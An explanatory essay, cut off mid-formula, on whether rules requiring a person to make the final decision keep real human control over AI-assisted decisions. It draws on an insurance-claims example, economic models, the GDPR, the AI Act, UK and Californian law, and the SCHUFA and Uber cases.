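# Whether human final-decision rules keep control over AI-assisted decisions

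## What a final-decision rule is, and when a human decision is real

A final-decision rule lets a machine prepare or recommend a decision but requires a person to make it. Lawmakers have taken up the idea in several places. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits solely automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

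Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day. Software reads each file and recommends paying the claim, paying part of it or refusing it. Twenty reviewers, each with six hours a day for review, sign the decisions. If every claim needs a signature, each reviewer handles 50 a day and has 7.2 minutes for each. If a reviewer would have signed whatever the software recommended, it seems more accurate to say that the software decided, even though her signature looks the same in the file as it would after careful review. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's proposal without an assessment that could have led to a different outcome.

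### Five forms of the rule

The office could give people the final decision in different ways. The simplest is to require a reviewer to sign off on every claim before it leaves the office. This covers every claim but leaves reviewers the least attention for each one.

Reserved decisions are those that a rule keeps for people however capable the machine becomes. The office might reserve any claim that involves a death or an accusation of fraud, and let the software settle the rest. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a similar division by risk. AI decides alone on routine tasks such as data entry, makes proposals under human supervision at moderate risk, and only supports a human decision at high risk, as with surgical robots. Company law had a similar division long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) notes that shareholders keep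 the right to decide on mergers and changes to the corporate charter, while directors have wide powers over other matters. How much control people keep under such a rule depends largely on who sets the boundary and who may change it.

A third kind of rule lets the software pay a claim by itself but requires a person to confirm any refusal. If the software recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 claims, each reviewer sees ten a day and has 36 minutes for each. Nobody looks at the other 800, so if the software pays a claim at half its proper value, nobody checks it unless the rule treats part-payment as a refusal.

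Under review on appeal, the software's decision takes effect first, and a person looks at it only if the claimant objects. Aghion and Tirole analyse a related arrangement, which they call "contingent delegation". A subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse him later at some loss to herself, so she steps in only when letting his decision stand would lose her more. In the insurance office, complaining is also a burden on the claimant, and an error that nobody contests stands.

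A fixed allocation ratio keeps the human share of decisions, work or voting weight constant. At one in five, reviewers would decide 200 of 1,000 daily claims themselves, regardless of how well the software could have handled them, though the ratio alone doesn't determine which 200.

### Formal and real authority

All five forms settle who has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call that right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can keep formal authority but lose real authority without anyone taking it from her.

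In the model a principal (the superior) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (her subordinate) looks into the options and recommends one. The principal can investigate too. Depending on her effort, she becomes fully informed with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, which he is with probability *e*, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

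*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. She therefore investigates up to the point where

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

The left side is what the principal gains by knowing instead of approving blindly, and the right side is the burden of a little more effort. In our case the reviewer is the principal, and *e* = 1 because we assume the software always has a recommendation. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both parties favour the same option. If that probability is 97%, looking into a claim gains the reviewer on average 3% of what is at stake in it. She therefore has less reason to look as the software gets better.

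Overload makes this worse. When the principal supervises *m* subordinates, her cost depends on her total effort, and the condition becomes (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*mE*). Here *m* can represent the number of files a reviewer has to check. With α and *e* fixed, total effort *mE* is also fixed, so doubling the files halves the chance that she knows enough to overrule the software on any one of them. Urgency has a similar effect, because the principal cuts her investigation short when delay costs money, and approves without checking if she trusts the agent enough.

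This model fits the insurance office imperfectly. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate shows more initiative when his superior interferes less, so they conclude that the best organisation always runs with some overload. Claims software does not improve when it is checked less, so the office does not get this benefit. The principal in the model also bears the loss from a bad choice herself, whereas a reviewer's mistakes fall mostly on claimants and her employer. If anything, the reviewer has less to gain from examining a claim than the equation suggests, unless her employer or conscience gives her another reason to do so.

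### What the reviewer needs

Meaningful human control is control by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Sterz and colleagues, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, see the purpose of oversight as reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

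Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does nothing, does not count. The reviewer has only a pseudo-option if the claims she rejects go back to the same software and return with the same recommendation, or if a manager routinely reinstates the recommendation she rejected. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes something close to this in Poland's public employment offices between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

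Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though far from everything. The reviewer needs the file, the terms of the policy, some idea of where the software tends to go wrong, and time to put these together. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weak spots or concentrating on borderline grades. The study was small and qualitative, but it suggests that a rule that requires people to check every case can push them to work in a way they themselves think is poor.

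Self-control means that a reviewer can choose any option open to her and carry it out. By the forty-fifth file of the day, she may have a complete file and a working reject button but be too tired to use the file to decide whether to reject. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. A bonus that depends on closing files gives her a reason not to. Having to write a report each time she overrides the software does the same more subtly, if she expects to have trouble explaining herself. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and issued debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.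 The EDPS says they had the power and understanding to override in theory but lacked the right intentions. That judgment seems slightly harsh. Such targets also use up the time employees need to find out that a notice is wrong, so epistemic access probably failed as well.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together also the conditions for moral responsibility. If they are right, a reviewer who lacks any of these is not morally responsible for a wrongful refusal, even if she signed it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. People seem to notice when they lack that agency. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than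 those with one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

### Tracking and tracing

A human reviewer is only one part of the system that produces a decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven examine the whole system, including both people and machines. They wrote about autonomous weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to discuss such weapons. The two philosophers argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

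Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that its output would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Suppose the claims software recommends refusing a burst-pipe claim because the claimant filed it at night, and filing at night was correlated with fraud in the training data. The refusal might be correct, but if a plumber's report proving the damage would have changed neither the recommendation nor the reviewer's approval, the decision does not track the reasons for paying or refusing claims.

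Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Tracing fails if, for example, the office's data team knows the software is weak on flood claims but assumes the reviewers will deal with those, while the reviewers know they are answerable for flood claims but believe the software handles them well. Between them, the two groups know everything that matters, but no one person has both kinds of understanding.

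This account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. An insurer that deliberately tunes its software to refuse borderline claims might therefore satisfy both conditions, with executives holding the control and the reviewer contributing nothing. Anyone who wants a final-decision rule to protect claimants needs more than tracking and tracing. But the account also allows people to exercise real control when they design and deploy a system, without signing off on each case.

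### Why a 97% approval rate proves nothing alone

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues quote the standard description, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it then makes sense to attend to other things. People can also rubber-stamp decisions without this bias. For example, the overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals without checking them because she correctly judges that checking isn't worth the effort.

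Two measures help show what reviewers are doing. The override rate is the share of all machine proposals that reviewers reject or change. The catch rate is the share of the machine's *wrong* proposals that reviewers reject or correct. An office can calculate the override rate from its own records, but to calculate the catch rate it must know independently which proposals were wrong.

Suppose the reviewers approve 970 of the day's 1,000 proposals and override 30. For simplicity, let every override of a wrong proposal put it right and every override of a sound one spoil it. The same 97% approval rate then fits all of these days:

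| What happened | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones overridden | Sound ones overridden | Catch rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Overrides fell at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 3% | about 58 |
| Reviewers overrode only sound proposals | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 60 |
| The software had a bad day | 130 | 30 | 0 | 23% | 100 |

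If software makes 1,000 proposals and 970 are sound, a 97% approval rate is right when the 30 proposals that reviewers reject are the faulty ones. If only one of those 30 is faulty, there are 58 wrong outcomes, because reviewers have approved 29 faulty proposals and rejected 29 sound ones. If none of the 30 is faulty, there are 60. Accepting every proposal would have produced only 30 wrong outcomes, so in both cases review has made things worse.

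More generally, let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound proposals that reviewers override. The override rate is then *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*, which has three unknowns, so the override rate alone does not determine the catch rate. However high it is, it does not guarantee that reviewers caught any errors, because every proposal they overrode could have been sound. If *w* is known, the catch rate can be at most the override rate divided by *w*. For example, if an audit found 130 wrong proposals on a day with 30 overrides, at least 100 errors must have got through.

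Reviewers who seldom overrule a tool may still have real control over the decision. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls it a classic case of automation bias, largely because officers frequently followed its recommendations, but they would also have done so if the tool was mostly right. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate does not make a proposal they expect to be refused, so a superior with a great deal of real authority may seldom overrule anyone. Software that engineers have retrained on reviewers' past rejections could produce the same pattern.

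Defenders of final-decision rules hold that a person should make the final decision when it matters to other people, because a person can notice what the software missed and can answer for the result. Supporters of a fixed human share want the rule to set that share as a number, so that the human part does not shrink as the software improves. Sceptics think the rule gives false assurance, because reviewers who cannot catch errors approve a flawed system and then take the blame for it. Others expect competition to shrink whatever the rules reserve for people, as organisations that wait for human judgement fall behind rivals that do not.

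## The case for reserving the final decision to a person

Suppose the insurance office refuses a claim for storm damage. The claimant can sue the insurer whether or not a person read her file, but defenders of the final-decision rule also want her to have a reviewer who considered her particular claim and can defend the refusal. The reviewer has to give reasons that concern her roof, while the executive who bought the software can defend it only by its average accuracy. If the software is right about 97% of claims, that may be an excellent reason to use it, but it doesn't answer a claimant who believes she is among the other 3%.

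Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes another reason for such laws, which is that a person who will bear responsibility for an error has an incentive to prevent it, whereas a reprimand has no effect on software. But if Sterz and colleagues are right about the conditions for responsibility, this argument only works when the review is real. A reviewer who had no way of knowing that the refusal was wrong can offer the claimant only the software's output. Defenders of the rule therefore have at least as much reason as sceptics to object to rubber-stamping.

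The claimant must also be able to contest the decision. To do so, she needs to reach someone who knows how it was made and someone who can change it, and these may be different people. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. Those clients generally do not have the information needed to explain a score, so OQ could have asked both SCHUFA and the lender without learning why she was refused.

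This argument supports requiring a person only on appeal, so software could still make the first decision. But people have to know they can appeal. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

The argument from discretion is that a person who knows an individual case can see when a general rule fits it badly. SCHUFA's scores, for example, are based on the assumption that a person will behave like others who share her characteristics, which can be accurate for the group and wrong for her. The EDPS describes how Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise grades by each school's past performance. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.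 Under such a formula, an outstanding student at a school with poor past results would have had little chance of showing her ability.

The best argument for having a person look at every refusal seems to be that the software may score as routine the claim that most needs discretion. The EDPS would like systems to settle ordinary claims and pass unusual ones to a person, and gives the example of welfare software that alerts an official when income records conflict or when there are signs of undocumented hardship. But it also warns that systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence.

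### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France included an early version of the rule in its data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision even partly on an automated profile of the person, while public authorities and private bodies could use a profile as long as it was not the only basis. The EU adopted the weaker restriction in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation.

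The GDPR replaced the directive and kept the word "solely" in Article 22. The article applies to decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it.

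If any human act were enough to make a decision not "solely" automated, an insurer could escape these rules by adding a signature. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent that with joint guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This is close to the definition of meaningful human control, except that the guidelines do not explain how to establish what a reviewer considered.

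Article 22 may soon be weaker. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. At present a claimant can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for her contract, since a person could have decided the claim. According to PPC Land, the proposal states explicitly that the option of a human decision does not prevent an organisation from deciding by automated means alone. The proposal was still not law in August 2026.

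### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU therefore had to rule on whether calculating the number could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU considered each condition of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court found the term broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The decision also had to have a significant effect, and the German court that referred the case had found that lenders drew strongly on the score and that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when it was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. If it did not, the court reasoned, organisations could circumvent the article by treating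 the score as mere preparation, and people like OQ would have nobody to get an explanation from. Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

This makes it much harder to hide automation behind a human signature, but the test is imprecise. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The court set no threshold for "strongly". The evidence was essentially a pattern of outcomes, which, like the 97% approval rate, has more than one explanation. A credit officer who investigates every low score and agrees with nearly all of them will produce almost the same figures as one who accepts every score without review.

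The ruling's reach is also unclear. The CJEU's reasoning about circumvention concerns three-party cases, where one company scores a person and another decides. This would fit our insurance office if it bought fraud scores from an outside firm. If the insurer runs its own software, it holds all the information the claimant needs, and that part of the reasoning is much weaker. The EDPS would close this gap by presuming automation wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. However, it offers this as advice on organising oversight and says its briefing is not a legal interpretation.

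### What Uber could not show

In a Dutch case, Uber said people had reviewed its decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and members of a risk team then investigated each case under internal protocols. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq. The district court accepted Uber's explanation and found "meaningful human intervention".

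In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* (2023), Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team had spoken to a blocked driver and taken the conversation into account in its decision. The fourth driver had been given a personal interview before Uber closed his account, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

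The two courts seem to have differed mainly in the evidence they required. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted signs that Uber had followed it in these cases. The appeal court's approach is better because only Uber had the records, and because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. The appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for giving the three drivers no explanation at all.

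Still, an interview is weak proof of control. It shows that a person was involved and that the driver got a hearing, but not that anything he said could have saved his account. A company might conclude from the ruling that it should hold more interviews and keep notes of them. Cases where the risk team had cleared a driver the software flagged would have been better evidence. An independent check of whether the team cleared the right drivers would have been stronger still.

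### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems. Providers of high-risk AI must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some kinds of biometric identification, two people must verify a match.

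The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. This is a weak requirement, because a reviewer on her forty-fifth file may be aware of the bias and still approve the file because she has only seven minutes. Article 26 comes closer to what she needs, since it requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires a person to decide each case, so an insurer could comply by having a small team monitor the software and intervene when something looked wrong.

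Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, but it has some surprising gaps. Nowak (2026), who presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*, points out that the entry on public assistance covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. A charity that uses software to rank its own applicants would usually fall outside it. In insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so our office could use software on burst-pipe claims without triggering Article 14.

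For most uses in Annex III, providers show compliance through documentation that they write and assess themselves. National authorities can later inspect it and impose fines, but none can have done so because the duties do not apply yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

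### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* writes the distinction between real and token review into UK law. It treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also declare by regulation that human involvement in particular kinds of case is or is not meaningful. The Act's new rules on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

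The Act also changed what follows when a decision fails the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise, a British insurer may let software refuse claims by itself if it tells claimants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The advantage is that an insurer that can lawfully admit nobody read the file has less reason to pretend that someone reviewed it. The disadvantage is that a person now gets involved only after the refusal, and only for claimants who ask.

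The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains how the regulator interprets the test. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that consultation would run until 29 May, with final guidance due in the summer. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. Many employers would apparently fail to meet these requirements. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software, and A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement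 inconsistently.

An organisation could prove that a reviewer had authority over a decision with a job description and a working override button. To show that she could influence the decision, it would also need to show that she had enough time and information, which is much harder to establish from records.

### Only a person may refuse

Unlike the rules discussed so far, a refusal-only rule reserves the final decision to a person only when the decision is unfavourable, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals harm different people. If software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money and can correct the software. If it wrongly refuses one, a patient may go without care, and she is less able than the insurer to find out why or do anything about it.

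California adopted a rule of this kind for health insurance in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the rule covers delays and modifications, it applies to partial approvals that a rule limited to outright refusals would miss, such as approving ten sessions of therapy when the doctor asked for twenty.

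The California rule is also more specific than Article 22 about what a reviewer must look at, so state inspectors can check whether the person who signed was qualified and had the patient's history in front of her. It is harder to check whether she thought about it. A physician with a queue of recommended denials faces the same pressures as any other reviewer, though it helps that the queue is shorter because approvals don't need a physician's review.

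Nowak proposes a similar rule for aid agencies, under which "the system may build a queue for human review" but may never reject anyone. His model has been trained only on invented data, so there is no evidence yet of how the rule would work in practice. The rule could also fail to protect people when money is short. Suppose an agency can fund 300 households and the software ranks 1,000. If staff work down the list until the money runs out, the bottom 700 get nothing, although neither the software nor anyone else has rejected them. Under the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking would probably count as the decision. A refusal-only rule protects people best when approving one person does not leave less for others.

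The rule seems well suited to dismissals, since a worker fired over a mistaken fraud alert loses her income at once. Software could flag a driver for investigation, but a person would have to decide before the driver's pay stopped. Even a temporary suspension would count as a refusal under such a rule, because a driver cannot earn during it.

### Who checks, and who has paid

Outsiders rarely see a review take place. Data protection authorities mostly learn of token reviews from complaints, but the people affected have little way of knowing they have grounds to complain, since a rubber-stamped refusal looks like any other. Investigations are also slow and rare. French drivers complained about Uber's automated deactivations in 2020, and the resulting fine came six years later. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EU statistics cited by PPC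 Land.

Negligence law offers another way to enforce the rule. Htin would have courts apply an American test, the Learned Hand formula, to human oversight. A party is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose ten more minutes on a recommended refusal would cost our insurance office €8, 3% of these recommendations are wrong, the extra time would let the reviewer catch half of the errors, and a wrongly refused claimant loses €2,000. The extra minutes then prevent an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €30, so an office that doesn't provide them is negligent. The formula makes the insurer count the claimant's loss, which helps make up for the reviewer's small stake in getting the claim right.

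A court would need to know these numbers, but usually nobody does. Htin also points out that some systems are useful because they detect patterns that people cannot see. If a doctor is asked to verify such a system's findings, the burden *B* approaches infinity, so under the formula she no longer has to check them.

Uber has paid the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The penalty was for its delay in giving two drivers the explanation that the court had ordered in the 2023 appeal ruling, not for token review. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that the penalty grew by €4,000 a day, which means Uber disobeyed the court order for 146 days.

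The Dutch authority imposed the much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, gives the reason as "the complete absence of human intervention". Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and plans to appeal. CNIL lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud. Uber said its risk team had reviewed those decisions, but the appeal court found that, for three drivers, they were effectively automated.

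## The case for a fixed human share of decisions

In the Uber case, two courts disagreed about whether the same review procedure was real. Supporters of a fixed human share would avoid that dispute by putting a number in the rule. Suppose the law required people at our insurance office to decide 30% of claims. An inspector could pick a day and count how many of its claims a person decided, without having to work out what anyone was thinking.

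A number is also hard to reinterpret. Anyone who wants to lower the share from 30% to 20% has to change the rule openly, whereas the word "meaningful" can come to cover less over time, and British ministers can narrow it by regulation.

The main advantage of a fixed share is probably that it prevents a gradual decline in the proportion of claims people decide. Suppose that each year the software becomes good enough to take over a tenth of the claims people still decide. The evidence may justify each transfer, but people would decide only about 35% of claims after ten years and about 12% after twenty, without anyone having chosen those levels. A fixed share would require the office to set a minimum deliberately. The office would also keep some staff who can decide claims unaided, whom it will need if the software fails.

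### What the number counts

A human share can mean at least four things. It can be a share of cases, so that people decide 300 of the 1,000 claims, or a share of the work on each claim. It can be a voting weight, where a reviewer and the software both judge a claim and the reviewer's judgement counts for, say, 70% of the result. Or it can be a headcount, such as a requirement that two people sign. An office can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if one reviewer signs every claim without reading it, the office has a human share of 100% by cases but close to zero by work.

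The share of work is the hardest to define. If the office measures it in hours, its 20 reviewers put in 120 hours a day, while software that takes two seconds a file runs for about 33 minutes. By that measure, people do more than 99% of the work even if they approve everything. If the office counts steps instead, staff might do three out of ten by opening the post, scanning the documents and phoning the claimant, while the software makes the decision.

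The best-known ratio, the "30% rule" for AI, has this problem and several others. SlashGear's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI?* describes the rule as recommending that AI handle 70% of a workflow and people handle the remaining 30%, which needs creativity and critical thinking. It calls the rule's origins "hard to trace". BGR's *What Is The 30% Rule For AI?* gives the same version and one from education, in which no more than 30% of a student's essay should look AI-generated to the detection service Turnitin. Turnitin does not define such a rule. In a third version, 30% of a company's investment should go towards areas such as data quality and governance. upGrad's *What is the 30% rule for AI?*, from a company that sells courses, reverses the ratio, so that AI automates about 30% of tasks and people keep control of 70%.

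If "workflow" and "tasks" both mean claims, people at our office would decide 300 claims a day under SlashGear's version of the rule and 700 under upGrad's. upGrad calls the figure a starting benchmark and says organisations with more AI experience may safely automate more. This flexibility removes the main advantage of a fixed number, because the human share can then shrink as the software improves. None of these pages offers evidence for 30% over any other figure, so it seems best to treat the rule as a slogan.

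### Why the minimum becomes the actual share

A legal minimum on the share of decisions people make still lets an employer give them more. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) shows when a cost-minimising employer would give them only the minimum.

In their model, an organisation divides a task between people and AI systems. Each has a cost *C* and a risk *R*. For AI, the risk covers unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation, while for people it covers things like mistakes and staff turnover. The organisation weighs risk by a factor λ, so the full cost of using either is *C* + λ*R*. Let *H* be this full cost for the cheapest person, *A* the full cost for the cheapest AI system, and *h* the human share of the task. The organisation then pays

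*hH* + (1 − *h*)*A* = *A* + *h*(*H* − *A*).

If people cost more than AI (*H* > *A*), raising the human share of decisions, *h*, raises the total cost. The organisation therefore sets *h* at zero if there is no rule, and at exactly γ if a rule requires *h* to be at least γ. If people and AI cost the same, any share from γ upwards has the same total cost. If people cost less, the minimum makes no difference.

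Banerjee and Singh illustrate the model with an invented professional services firm. An analyst costs the firm $101,500 a year, including $7,500 for risk, and an AI system that does the same job costs about $41,000, including $30,000 for risk. A 30% human minimum would therefore cost the firm about $18,000 a year for each analyst's job. At the higher AI risk they associate with healthcare or defence, the system would cost about $66,000, still well below the analyst's cost. They base some of these values on wage and price data and assume others, including the risks, so the example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting what a real firm would do.

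The result depends on some strong assumptions. The most important is that costs are linear, so the last claim given to a person is worth exactly as much as the first. If a reviewer's first ten checks each day caught expensive mistakes and later checks caught very few, the office might choose a human share above the minimum without being told to. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that non-linear costs can produce such a mix of human and AI decisions. They also treat the task as separate from the organisation's other work, take the risks as given, and leave out office politics and staff morale. They assume throughout that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than human pay rises with skill. This makes AI more likely to be cheaper, but once it is, the result about the minimum follows from linear costs alone.

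In this model, a fixed share gives its supporters what they wanted, because the human share of decisions never falls below γ, however cheap AI becomes. But they should set γ to the share they want, since they probably won't get more. Liability can also keep people on some kinds of claim, without a quota. If the law makes the insurer pay enough for the software's mistakes, λ*R* rises until people are cheaper than the software for those claims.

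An office that wants to fill its quota as cheaply as possible will tend to give people the simplest claims if it can choose, since a cracked windscreen and a disputed death each count as one claim. The rule could instead require a random choice. If the software would get 30 of the 1,000 claims wrong, people who decide a random 300 would take over about nine of those 30 and leave the other 21 with the software. Sending people the most doubtful claims would be better, but in practice the software often has to identify them.

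### When the office grows

The 20 reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day between them. If they decide 30% of 1,000 claims, they have 24 minutes for each, up from 7.2 when every claim needed a signature. If the insurer expands and receives 10,000 claims a day, the reviewers must decide 3,000 of them and have 2.4 minutes for each.

| Claims a day | Decided by people | Human share | Minutes for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 24 minutes each |
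|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 24 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 12 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 2.4 | 200 |

A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes may only have time to glance at the software's recommendation and agree, but her decision still counts towards the 30%. An inspector who counts decisions will therefore find full compliance on every row.

Fixing the number of claims people decide, instead of the share, would not solve this. If people always decide 300 a day, they keep their 24 minutes per claim, but at 10,000 claims their share falls to 3%. To protect both the share and the time, the rule must tie staff to volume, here with one reviewer for every 50 claims the office receives. That seems to me better than the 30% rule alone, and it is nearly as easy to audit. It is also much more expensive, because the office has to hire 180 more reviewers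 as it grows, and it may have bought the software to avoid such hiring.

### Votes and scores

A rule could give the reviewer's opinion a fixed weight in each decision. The reviewer and the software would each vote to pay or refuse a claim, and the option with more than half the total weight would win. The weights would matter only when the two disagreed. A reviewer with 51% of the weight would win every disagreement, as would one with 99%, so either weight amounts to an ordinary final-decision rule. A reviewer with 49% would have no more say than one with 1%. A law that raised the human weight from 60% to 80% would change no decisions, even though it would look like a large increase in human control.

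Weights can mislead in a different way when there are more voters. Suppose the reviewer has 40% of the vote and two programs have 30% each. Any two of the three can outvote the third, so her extra 10 percentage points give her no extra power. If the programs run on the same model and always agree, they hold 60% together, so she never decides the outcome.

Weights do matter when the judgement is a number, such as how much to pay. Let *w* be the reviewer's formal weight, *r* the figure she writes down and *m* the software's figure. The office pays

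*wr* + (1 − *w*)*m*.

But if she has seen the software's figure, *r* may not be what she would have written by herself. Let *p* be the figure she would have reached alone, and let *k* be the fraction of the distance she moves from *p* towards *m*. This is the degree of anchoring, where 0 means she ignores the software and 1 means she copies it. Then

*r* = (1 − *k*)*p* + *km*,

and putting this into the payment formula gives

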